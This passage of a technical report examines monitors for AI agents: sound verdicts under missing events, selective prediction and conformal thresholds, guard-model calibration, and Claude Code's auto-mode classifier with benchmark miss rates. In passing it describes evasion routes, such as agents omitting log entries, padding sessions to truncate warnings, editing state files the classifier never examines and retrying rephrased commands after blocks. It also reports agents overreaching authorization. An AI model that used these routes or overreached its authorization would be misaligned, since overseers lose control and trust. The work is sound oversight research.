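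*What can we monitor over unreliable channels?* (Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister, 2021) describes a version of the logic that splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". "Presumably true" means that the rule would hold if the run stopped now, and "presumably false" means that it would not. For the rule "every request eventually gets a reply", the verdict would be "presumably false" while any request is unanswered.

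Other rules can never be shown to be true or false from a finite record. One example is "the agent saves its work infinitely often", because any finite record could continue with endless saves or with none. The rule about requests and replies has the same problem, since a reply could always come later. Bauer and colleagues tried to build monitors for 97 usable formulas from a collection of rules that engineers had written for real systems. For 43 of them, the monitor could only return "inconclusive" (elsewhere the paper gives the number as 44).

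Adding a deadline can fix some of these rules. If every request must get a reply within ten minutes, the monitor can return "false" when ten minutes pass without a reply. Someone writing rules for an agent should check in advance that a monitor could detect each rule failing, since otherwise it will never raise an alert.

### When events go missing

So far the monitor has received every event. When some are lost, it can return a definite verdict that is wrong. With the backup rule, this can happen in both directions:

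| What happened | What reached the monitor | Monitor's value | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| delete, backup | backup | True | False |
| backup, delete | delete | False | True |
| backup | nothing | Inconclusive | True |

The backup rule is an exception to the principle that one clear sign of harm is enough for an unsafe verdict. A deletion breaches the rule only if there was no earlier backup, and if the record of a backup is lost, it can look as if none was made. For "never delete the production database", a record of the deletion is enough to show a breach.

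Kauffman and colleagues call a verdict trustworthy if it is guaranteed to be correct despite a given kind of damage to the record, such as lost or reordered events. They prove that a verdict guaranteed correct despite one instance of the damage is guaranteed correct despite any number. So if lost events can ever make a verdict wrong, losing a single event is enough in some run. A monitor that receives 99.9% of events therefore has no guarantee for the backup rule, although it will probably be right most of the time. *Runtime Verification of LTL on Lossy Traces* (Joshi, Tchamgoue and Fischmeister, 2017) gives an algorithm for determining in advance whether a monitor can soundly check a given rule when some events go missing.

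*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor must sometimes be able to answer "unknown". Suppose a violation requires two events on different machines: one agent copies a customer list to a shared folder, and another emails the folder to an outsider. The monitor has a record of the copying but none of an email. There may have been no email, or an attacker may have blocked the report of it. The monitor has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer, and either "violation" or "no violation" would be wrong in one of them.

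If messages can take any length of time to arrive, waiting until a deadline doesn't settle the matter. So no monitor can always answer by the deadline, never answer "unknown" and never be wrong. (The paper uses "sound" in a stricter sense than usual, which rules out false alarms as well as missed violations.)

Their solution, like the record for cleanup.sh, keeps the completeness of the evidence separate from the judgement. A finding of "violation" stands even if some evidence is missing, because the paper mostly deals with incidents that a set of recorded events can prove. A finding of "no violation" becomes "unknown" unless the monitor can account for all the relevant events.

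Each machine numbers its events so that the monitor can detect gaps. If the monitor holds events 1, 2 and 4, it can detect that event 3 is missing. For the backup rule, if event 4 is a deletion, event 3 might have been the backup, so the monitor should wait or return "unknown". Numbering alone doesn't reveal the loss of the last event, since no later number follows it. So each machine also regularly sends a short summary with the highest number it has used. If the summary doesn't arrive in time, the monitor marks that machine's evidence as unavailable.

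Kekatos and colleagues tested this on a swarm of four surveillance robots directed by a language model. They dropped some messages, jammed one robot, and looked for cases where a monitor wrongly reported no violation while treating its evidence as complete. In nine incidents, the new method never made this error. A central monitor that used whatever evidence arrived made it three times, and separate monitors on each robot made it all nine times because no single robot had all the evidence.

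In another experiment, the summaries took up 24 of the 364 bytes that each robot sent per reporting period. The monitor gave 25 false all-clears in 72 verdicts without the summaries and none in 69 with them, though 26 of those 69 were "unknown". When the robots sent only summaries and no events, all 69 verdicts were "unknown", so the monitor gave no false reassurance but could not detect anything either.

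The method assumes that the machines report honestly, even if the network doesn't deliver their reports. An agent that can write to its own log could leave out an event and number the rest without a gap.

### Asking about commands that the checker cannot parse

A permission checker for shell commands can be built on the same principle as a sound analyser. It has a short list of commands presumed harmless, such as `ls`, which lists the contents of a folder. It also has a parser, which breaks a command line into its parts but handles only a small, simple portion of the shell's language. If the checker can parse the whole line and every part is on the list, it allows the line. Otherwise it asks the user.

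| Command line | What the checker can establish | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `ls build` | One listed command with a fixed argument | Allow |
| `ls build && rm -r build` | Two commands, and `rm` is not on the list | Ask |
| `rm -r "$(cat target.txt)"` | The target depends on a file | Ask |
| `ls "$(cat target.txt)"` | The target depends on a file | Ask |

The last command would only list a folder, so the question is a false alarm. The checker's developers could prevent it by extending the parser to cover more of the language, but each extension could introduce an error.

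The alternative is to search the line for dangerous commands and allow it as safe if the search finds none. A command assembled from pieces of text would get past this search, but the strict checker would flag it for review without having to recognise the trick.

The strict checker still depends on assumptions, which its developers should state. The shell must split the line in the same way as the parser, the name `ls` must refer to the usual program, and every command on the list must be harmless with any arguments. The last assumption is easy to get wrong. For example, `find` is mainly for searching, but with the option `-delete` it deletes what it finds.

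Strict checking also reduces the number of tasks agents finish. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested ten models and found that agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with a strict checker and 93 without one, with the losses concentrated in smaller models. That is a large loss if nobody is available to review the commands the checker leaves undecided. It may be acceptable if a user can approve those commands quickly and still reads them first.

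### What the user wanted

Developers of agent monitors can adopt much of this practice. They can list the assumptions behind a "safe" verdict, log when those assumptions fail, and treat "unknown" as a normal answer instead of an error.

But soundness is always relative to a specification, and for many agent actions nobody has written one. An analyser might prove that the command `rm -r build` deletes the folder "build" and nothing else. That is right if the user asked for it, and harmful if the folder holds the only copy of a week's results. The command is the same in both cases, and a better analyser wouldn't be able to tell them apart, because what the user wanted is not a property of the code.

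Developers can turn part of the user's intent into a rule that software can check, such as "delete only folders that the user has named". A proof can then show that the agent follows the rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule matches the intent. This rule would let the agent delete the build folder after a user writes "don't touch build", because the user has named it. It would also stop the agent from deleting anything for a user who writes only "clean up when you're done", even though that user may well expect some folders to be deleted.

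Claude Code's auto mode uses a language model to make this kind of judgement. The model can interpret such remarks but can't prove that its interpretation is right, so a verdict of "safe" from such a monitor means "probably safe". SV-COMP's arithmetic still applies, but only if the monitor's confidence is a good guide to how often it is right.

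## Selective prediction: when a classifier should withhold its verdict

A language model that judges an agent's actions can attach a confidence score to each verdict, and its developers can withhold verdicts that score below a cut-off. Selective prediction is the branch of machine learning that studies where to set the cut-off and how far people can trust the remaining verdicts.

### Chow's reject rule

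The basic rule comes from the engineer C. K. Chow, who set it out in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong verdict costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. Let p be the probability that the classifier's most likely answer is right. Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when

1 − p < c, which is the same as p > 1 − c

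and abstain otherwise. One case doesn't affect another, so taking the cheaper option each time also gives the lowest total cost.

With only two possible answers, "harmful" and "acceptable", the rule gives two thresholds. If q is the probability that an action is harmful, the classifier answers "acceptable" when q is below c, answers "harmful" when q is above 1 − c, and abstains in between. If c is 0.2, for example, it abstains when q is between 0.2 and 0.8. If c is 0.5 or more, it never abstains, because even a random guess has an expected penalty no higher than the penalty for abstaining.

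SV-COMP's scoring follows the same rule, with c equal to 2/34, or about 5.9%.

The classifier doesn't need an exact probability, only one that puts each case on the right side of the threshold. When c is 0.2, for example, probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). However, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

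### Two thresholds for a monitor

A monitor's mistakes differ in cost. Let L be the cost of allowing a harmful action, b the cost of blocking an acceptable one, and c the cost of having a person review an action. Assume for now that the reviewer is always right. (Real reviewers make mistakes, which makes escalation less attractive.) The expected costs are then:

| Decision | Expected cost |
|---|---|
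| Allow | qL |
| Block | (1 − q)b |
| Escalate | c |

Allowing an action has a lower expected loss than escalating it when qL < c, so the monitor should allow the action when q is below c/L. Blocking has a lower expected loss than escalating when (1 − q)b < c, so the monitor should block when q is above 1 − c/b. It should escalate when q is between these two thresholds.

Suppose L = 1,000, b = 10 and c = 1. The thresholds are then 0.1% and 90%.

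| Probability of harm | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of escalating | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1 | Allow |
| 0.5% | 5 | 9.95 | 1 | Escalate |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1 | Escalate |
| 95% | 950 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

Without a reviewer, the monitor would have to switch from allowing to blocking at a single threshold, b/(L + b), or about 1%. A reviewer is worthwhile here if a review costs less than about 9.9.

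The costs can also vary by action, as in the version of Chow's rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If deleting a production database would cost 100,000 instead of 1,000, the monitor should allow the deletion only when the probability of harm is below 0.001%.

Thresholds this low are hard to apply. The monitor has to distinguish an action with a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm from one with a 1 in 200 chance, and a language model's stated confidence is rarely that fine-grained. Most later work therefore uses the confidence score only to rank verdicts from more to less reliable, and the developers then find a cut-off by testing.

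### The risk-coverage curve

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied how much accuracy a classifier gains by answering less often. The answer rate, which they call coverage, is the share of cases on which the classifier gives a verdict. The selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 cases:

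| Lowest confidence accepted | Verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Answer rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 40% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 700 | 14 | 70% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 45 | 90% | 5% |
| No minimum | 1,000 | 80 | 100% | 8% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the one before it. With a good confidence score, the curve stays low until the answer rate is high. If the score were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 8%, because withholding verdicts would remove the same proportion of correct and wrong ones.

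Selective risk can make a monitor look better than it is because harmful actions are rare. If 0.2% of actions are harmful, a monitor that marks every action safe has an answer rate of 100% and a selective risk of 0.2%, but a miss rate of 100%. Developers should therefore look at the error rate among "safe" verdicts alone, compare it with the share of all actions that are harmful, and report the miss rate alongside it.

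### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The selective risk measured in a test is only an estimate, and a developer who tries many thresholds may pick one that did well by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a procedure that accounts for this. It takes a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate r, an acceptable chance δ that the guarantee is wrong, and m labelled cases not used in training.

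1. Sort the m cases by confidence.
2. Take the confidence of the middle case as a trial threshold.
3. Count the accepted cases, n, and the errors among them, e.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, as described below.
5. If the bound is below r, try a lower threshold, which accepts more cases. Otherwise try a higher one.
6. Keep halving the range in this way for k steps, where k is log₂ m rounded up, and return the final threshold with its bound.

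The bound in step 4 is the error rate B at which a result as good as the observed one would be very unlikely. For a single threshold fixed in advance, it is the B that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to e) of C(n, j) Bʲ (1 − B)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases from n. The left side is the probability of e or fewer errors in n cases if the true error rate is B. With no errors, it reduces to (1 − B)ⁿ = δ. For 300 accepted cases and δ = 5%, B is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. So 300 accepted cases without an error show, at 95% confidence, that the true error rate is below about 1%.

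Even a few errors raise the number of cases needed:

| Errors among accepted cases | Cases needed for a 1% bound | Cases needed for a 0.1% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |

The search tries k thresholds, and each could give a lucky result, so the procedure replaces δ with δ/k. With 513 to 1,024 labelled cases, k is 10, and a 1% bound requires 528 accepted cases without an error instead of 299.

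Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Their classifier was wrong on about 6.5% of them. With a target error rate of 1% and δ set at 0.1%, it answered on 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the confidence score, but the answer rate does. On ImageNet, a harder collection, they compared two scores at an answer rate of 60%, and the error rate was 10% with one and more than 20% with the other.

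A monitor's developers would need the right-hand column of the table. A 1% bound on the error rate among "safe" verdicts means little if only 0.2% of actions are harmful, because a monitor that marked everything safe would meet it. Showing that a monitor meets the 0.1% threshold from the cost example requires someone to check nearly 3,000 "safe" verdicts and find no errors.

### Language-model judges

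*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied this approach to language models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. A verdict counts as an error if it disagrees with the majority of human annotators.

*Learn then Test* (2021) treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. The search starts at the strictest threshold, moves to more lenient ones in a fixed order, and stops at the first one that fails. It can choose a threshold that is too lenient only if the first such threshold passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The method therefore doesn't have to divide δ by the number of thresholds it tries.

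The researchers also needed a better confidence score, because the judges were overconfident. On one set of chat answers, GPT-4's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. This figure is the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The researchers instead prompted the model five times, each time with a few examples of a different person's preferences, and averaged the results, so that confidence was low when the simulated people disagreed. This cut the gap to 9.5 points.

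Finally, they arranged three models in a cascade. The cheapest model judges each case first, and the case moves to a stronger model only if the cheaper one isn't confident enough. If none of the three is confident enough, the system abstains.

They tested the cascade on summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement with people and δ set at 10%. They repeated the test 1,000 times, each time setting the thresholds on a different random sample of 500 cases.

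| Method | Answer rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering whenever its own probability is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with the threshold that just met the target on the 500 cases | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the guaranteed threshold | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The second row shows why the safety margin matters. A threshold with no margin missed the target in about half the runs, while the cascade met it in 90.8% of them with an answer rate only two percentage points lower.

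People also disagreed more on the cases where the cascade abstained. That is encouraging for preferences, where hard cases often divide people, but an action can be dangerous even if everyone who reads the transcript agrees that it looks fine.

### Conformal methods for agents

Conformal methods also set a threshold from labelled cases, but their guarantee usually holds on average, while Jung and colleagues' holds with a stated probability for the particular threshold chosen. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a conformal method for agents that operate a phone. A model called the Guardian gives each proposed tap or keystroke a risk score between 0 and 1. The system runs the action if the score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise passes it to a second model, which decides whether to abort, reconsider or ask the user.

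To set the threshold, the developers take n labelled actions and choose a harm budget α. For each possible threshold, they count the harmful actions that it would let through, H. They then use the highest threshold for which

(H + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 in the numerator treats the next action as if it were harmful and got through. With 999 labelled actions and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine harmful ones. If it lets none through, 99 labelled actions are enough for the same budget, compared with 299 for a bound at 95% confidence. But the guarantee holds only on average over the samples the developers might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can give a threshold that exceeds the budget.

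Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as limiting harm to 1% of the actions that run without approval, but their formula divides by all the actions the agent proposes. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions and the system runs 100 without approval, 10 of which are harmful. The system has met its 1% budget, though 10% of the actions it ran were harmful. *CRC-Router* (2026), which calibrates medical AI systems, controls the same quantity and calls it "wrong-accept risk". This risk equals the answer rate multiplied by the selective risk, so a system can meet any budget by answering rarely enough. Someone who relies on individual "safe" verdicts needs to know the selective risk itself.

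CORA's results were mixed. On 150 tasks designed to tempt a phone agent into harm, its harm rate was 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for AutoGLM, an agent run without a guard. CORA was much better at intervening at the right moments, scoring 85% to AutoGLM's 40% on a measure that penalises both missed and needless interventions. On another benchmark, it caught 76% of unsafe cases but flagged 54% of safe ones.

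Both kinds of guarantee assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. The conformal version requires new and labelled cases to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping a new case with any labelled one would not change the probabilities. Actions within one session break this assumption because each depends on those before it. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku, 2026) therefore calibrates on whole agent runs instead of single steps, combining each run's step-level risk scores into one score.

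### Calibration and ranking in guard models

A guard model is a classifier trained to detect harmful text, and several studies from 2026 examine whether its confidence is useful. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general language models and four guard models on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. All six general models were overconfident. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a single number fitted to labelled cases, largely corrected this, cutting calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

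But temperature scaling keeps the verdicts in the same order. If a company sends the least confident half to human reviewers, the same half goes to them before and after the correction. What helps there is good ranking, and the models varied a lot:

| Model | Error rate on all texts | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% |
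| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% |

OLMo had one of the lowest calibration errors of the six, yet it missed 54% of the harmful texts. So a low calibration error alone is a poor reason to choose a monitor. The guard models were better calibrated on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half the harmful texts, many of which fell outside the four types of harm its policy covers.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) adds a measure better suited to monitors, the share of cases a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. A confidence threshold won't catch these errors. Qwen3Guard was among the best guards at classifying texts but did badly on this measure.

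A separate model can also supply the confidence score. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict is right, given only the text and the verdict. It used 13 data sets and always tested the predictors on one they hadn't seen. The three guards were right on only 58% to 69% of cases. If up to 10% of the kept verdicts could be wrong, the best predictors could keep 23.8% to 36.1% of all verdicts by selecting those they rated most likely to be right.

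The predictors ranked verdicts usefully on unfamiliar data, but their probabilities were off by at least 20 percentage points on average. So a developer can't assume that a threshold of 0.9 gives 90% accuracy, and needs labelled cases from the system's actual use to set the threshold. Faulkner and colleagues designed their method for services whose privacy rules stop anyone from reading users' texts, and those services may have no labelled cases.

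Developers can also train a model to choose "I don't know" as one of its answers. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this from a threshold that the calling program applies afterwards, and notes that a system can use both. An external threshold is probably the safer default, because *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that language models failed to abstain when they should have, even though their stated confidence remained informative.

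### Confidence in an incomplete record

All these methods calculate confidence from what the monitor was shown. Suppose the user has written "remove the old databases", and an agent asks to delete one called "reports-old". The software has cut an earlier message from the monitor's input, in which the user said that the finance team still needs that database. The deletion looks authorised in the text that remains, so 99% confidence may be reasonable given that text, and a better-calibrated model might be just as confident.

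Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, separate two probabilities that are easy to confuse. In terms of a monitor, they are:

- P(harm | what the monitor saw)
- P(harm | what the monitor saw, and which parts were missing)

One example is a model that predicts severe brain injury in emergency patients, partly from whether they take blood thinners. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer that question, so a missing answer is itself a sign of injury. A model that ignores it will underestimate the risk.

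The two probabilities are equal only if, given what the monitor saw, the gap carries no further information about harm. This is plausible if a faulty server loses one log entry in a hundred at random. It is much less plausible if an agent has deleted the entries that record its misuse, or if an attacker has padded the session until the user's warning no longer fits in the monitor's input.

To see what this does to a threshold, suppose that 10,000 actions look equally routine to a monitor that takes no account of gaps:

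| Record | Actions | Harmful | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,800 | 4 | 0.04% |
| Truncated | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| All | 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% |

The monitor gives each action a harm probability of 0.08%, which is correct on average. This is below the 0.1% threshold set by the costs used earlier, so the monitor allows every action. But the harm probability in the truncated group is 20 times the threshold. Reviewing those 200 actions would cost 200 and prevent harm worth 4,000.

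This monitor could still pass a test of its average error rate. In *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for conformal methods that predict a range for some quantity. The average guarantee holds whatever the reason inputs are missing, as long as they go missing in the same way in the calibration cases and the new ones. But it can fail for particular combinations of missing inputs. In their simulation, ranges meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so far less often when the most informative of three inputs was missing.

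Even the average becomes inaccurate if the share of truncated records changes. If sessions grow longer and that share rises from 2% to 10%, with the same harm rate in each group, about 24 of the 10,000 actions (0.24%) will be harmful. That is more than twice the threshold, and no confidence score has changed. The developers may also have underestimated the rate from the start. People need enough evidence to label an action reliably, so a labelled set probably contains mostly complete records. In this example, a set with only complete records would give a harm rate of 0.04%, half the true figure.

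Reweighting can correct part of this. Feng and colleagues give more weight to labelled cases from apps that are more common in use than in the labelled set. A developer could do the same for truncated sessions, and in this example would get the correct 0.24%. But reweighting assumes that truncated sessions are as dangerous as before. If attackers start padding sessions, and the harm rate among truncated ones rises from 2% to 20%, the developer will learn of it only by labelling new cases.

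### Accounting for missing evidence

The simplest remedy is to give the monitor information about the gap, such as a field that records how many words the software cut. Catoire and colleagues show that a model with such indicators can learn the right probability whatever causes the gaps, even causes linked to harm, because it learns from the training data how often each kind of gap goes with a bad outcome. In simulations with up to 70% of one input missing, methods that used an indicator came close to the best possible predictions in all five scenarios. Methods that just filled in plausible values came reliably close only when the gaps carried no information about the outcome.

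Indicators work only for gaps that some part of the system detects. They also need enough labelled examples of each kind of gap, and ten inputs that can each be present or missing make 1,024 combinations. The reasons for the gaps must also stay the same, because Catoire and colleagues warn that if they change after training, the damage can cancel out the benefit of using indicators. For example, a monitor that learned about truncation from harmless server faults would treat a truncated record as a sign of harmless activity even when an attacker had caused the truncation.

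Developers can also calibrate on records they have deliberately made incomplete. When a new case arrives with some inputs missing, Zaffran and colleagues hide the same inputs in the calibration cases before calculating the error margin. For a monitor, developers could take complete transcripts with known outcomes, remove the first half of each, and find the threshold at which the monitor's verdicts still meet the target. The labels remain reliable because whoever assigned them saw the whole transcript.

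A monitor with poorer evidence would probably abstain more. Faulkner and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the predicting model received only a noisy numerical fingerprint of each text. With 10% of verdicts allowed to be wrong, the model could keep 14.4% of them for one guard and less than 2% for the other two. A system whose threshold is set by an allowed error rate answers less often when evidence is poor, instead of making more errors.

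The strict version of Zaffran and colleagues' method assumes that inputs go missing completely at random, the assumption most likely to fail for a monitor. Cutting ordinary transcripts reveals harms whose evidence was in the part removed, but it doesn't reproduce the sessions an attacker would choose to pad, so it would understate the 2% in the example.

Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, extend the guarantee to inputs missing for any reason, but their method first fills in the missing values with plausible ones. This is feasible for a patient's blood pressure but hard for a script that nobody has seen. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that an exact guarantee for every combination of missing inputs can make predictions too vague to be useful. A monitor with such a guarantee might escalate nearly every case with missing inputs.

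Training a model to become less confident as evidence disappears has failed to improve selective prediction in at least one study. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) tested this on questions about images, hiding more and more of the part needed for the answer. When the model answered about half the questions, the error rate was 35.9% using the trained score and 27.3% using the model's ordinary confidence.

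The remaining option is to test whether the evidence is sufficient before looking at confidence. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does this for scientific claims by breaking each claim into the conditions that must hold, checking the evidence for each condition, and only then applying a confidence threshold. A monitor could do the same with a list of what a "safe" verdict requires. For the deletion of "reports-old", the list might include the command, the contents of the database and every message from the user. If the system has cut any message, the verdict is "could not inspect", however confident the model is.

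This test assumes that the list covers everything that matters and that the system can tell when an item is missing, but it doesn't require gaps to be random or their causes to stay the same. A language model can also be overconfident when it judges whether the remaining messages are enough to establish what the user wanted.

Once the system has found a gap, it may not need a precise estimate of the risk. With the costs used here, it should escalate any action with a probability of harm above 0.1%, unless the probability is high enough to block the action. In the earlier example of a company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day, about 0.2% of the actions the monitor inspected were harmful. An uninspected action of average risk would therefore be worth reviewing. To let such actions through, the company would need a reason to think they are safer than average.

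## How permission checkers in coding agents handle actions they cannot judge

Claude Code's auto mode exempts file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder from inspection. Anthropic considers these safer than average because reads and searches change nothing, and programmers can usually undo a bad edit. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits elsewhere on the computer.

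Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as a research preview for one type of subscription. Interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, so many people rely on it without having chosen it.

### One task in auto mode

Suppose a user with access to a shared computing cluster tells the agent to "cancel my job". In a real incident that Anthropic describes, the agent queried the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. With two steps added, the session might go like this:

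| Agent's action | What auto mode does |
|---|---|
| Read the cluster settings file in the project folder | Runs it without the classifier |
| Correct an address in that file | Runs it without the classifier |
| Run a command that lists the cluster's jobs | Sends it to the classifier |
| Run a command that cancels job abc123 | Sends it to the classifier |

According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, a user's rule that allows or forbids a command usually determines whether it runs, without involving the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the agent run almost anything unexamined. It also sends a few kinds of edits inside the project to the classifier, such as changes to Claude Code's own settings.

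The classifier first runs the cancellation command through a quick filter, which is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If the filter flags the command, the slower pass compares the action with a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. This user asked the agent to cancel a job but didn't name abc123, and the classifier is instructed to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised, so it should block the command.

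### What the classifier cannot see

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except lookups such as file searches) and the project's file of standing instructions. It doesn't read the agent's own messages or tool results, since either could mislead it.

Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the tool results. If a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block the transfer without reading the file, because the user never asked the agent to send them. Anthropic also tried a version that read only tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

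The drawback is that the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up "abc123" or invented it. It has no verdict for this uncertainty, so it must either allow or block the action. Its instructions favour blocking, so it will sometimes stop an agent that found the right job. The default rules let an agent delete jobs it created earlier in the session. But if the cluster assigns each job's number on accepting it, that number appears only in a tool result, and the classifier may be unable to confirm that the exception applies.

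Scripts cause a similar problem. When the agent runs a script it wrote earlier in the session, the classifier can read the script because its text is part of an earlier tool call. But if the script was in the project before the session began, the classifier may have only its name.

The classifier rereads limits the user has set, such as "don't push", from the transcript at each check. Anthropic warns that a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that must hold throughout.

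### Anthropic's error rates

Alongside the March 2026 tests on real tool calls described earlier, Anthropic ran the classifier on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company, many of them disguised. The classifier missed 5.7% of these, compared with 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach.

The sample of 52 is small. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to 9 misses, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

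(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the range is about 9% to 30%. For the 1,000 synthetic cases, it is much narrower, from 4.4% to 7.3%.

The interval accounts only for chance, but the 52 cases were not a random sample. Anthropic took them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

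### AmPermBench: never examined, or examined and allowed

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how many unauthorised actions auto mode never examined and how many it examined and allowed. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks from routine software operations, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each request has a clear goal but leaves something unclear, such as which files the agent may delete. The researchers checked 253 state-changing actions against an answer key of what the agent was allowed to change.

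Of these actions, 36.8% were edits to project files and never reached the classifier. The miss rate was 81.0% overall and 70.3% among the 160 actions that the classifier examined. The published percentages imply these counts:

| What happened | Unauthorised | Authorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never examined, so it ran | 51 | 42 | 93 |
| Examined and allowed | 64 | 47 | 111 |
| Examined and blocked | 27 | 22 | 49 |
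| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Of the 115 misses, 51 (44%) were edits that the classifier never examined. If it had examined them and missed them at the same 70.3% rate as the actions it did examine, it would have blocked about 15 of them, and the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to 70%.

The classifier blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block was almost no evidence of whether the action was authorised.

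Ji and colleagues built the tasks to be ambiguous, so these rates don't estimate how auto mode performs in ordinary use. The results do show a weakness in exempting edits from the classifier. The miss rate was highest, at 92.9%, on tasks to clean up stored files. When the command meant for the job was unavailable, agents often edited the file that recorded the system's state, which had the same effect. Auto mode exempts actions based on the tool the agent uses, so an edit can skip the classifier even when a command with the same effect would not. How often this matters will vary, since many companies keep such records on a server rather than in the project folder.

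Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on a later version of Claude Code. Auto mode allowed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%). They counted only actions that an agent submitted to the checker, so the right comparison is with 70.3%, not 81.0%. The lower rate is weak evidence of improvement, because there were only 24 cases and a different model acted as the agent.

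### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call. The refusal includes a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than work around the block. In the cluster example, the agent could ask the user which job to cancel. Anthropic says that a false block usually results in a single retry.

After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it pauses and asks the user to decide. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. The user may do no better than auto mode, since paid testers in an Anthropic study stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

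Nobody is available to answer during an unattended run, such as one a script starts overnight. In March 2026, Claude Code ended the run when it reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

This stops a few false alarms from ending a long job, but it also removes a limit on how often an agent can try. Suppose the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent. An agent that tried three phrasings of a harmful command would get at least one through about 43% of the time, and with ten phrasings it would succeed about 84% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that flags a harmful command once will often flag it again when it is rephrased, so the true figures are probably lower.

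### When the classifier gives no verdict

Anthropic's error reference for Claude Code describes several ways in which the check itself can fail:

| What went wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier model is overloaded or times out | Doesn't run the action; the agent usually tries again |
| The classifier's reply is unreadable | Blocks the action |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request | Blocks the action and tells the agent to continue with other tasks |
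| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user, or doesn't run the action if nobody is there |
| Anthropic's server, which does the checking in many sessions, returns no verdict | Denies the action, and stops after ten such responses in a row |

All of these cases fail closed. Claude Code can also deny a command that a user's own script changed after the server reviewed it, because the review didn't cover the changed version.

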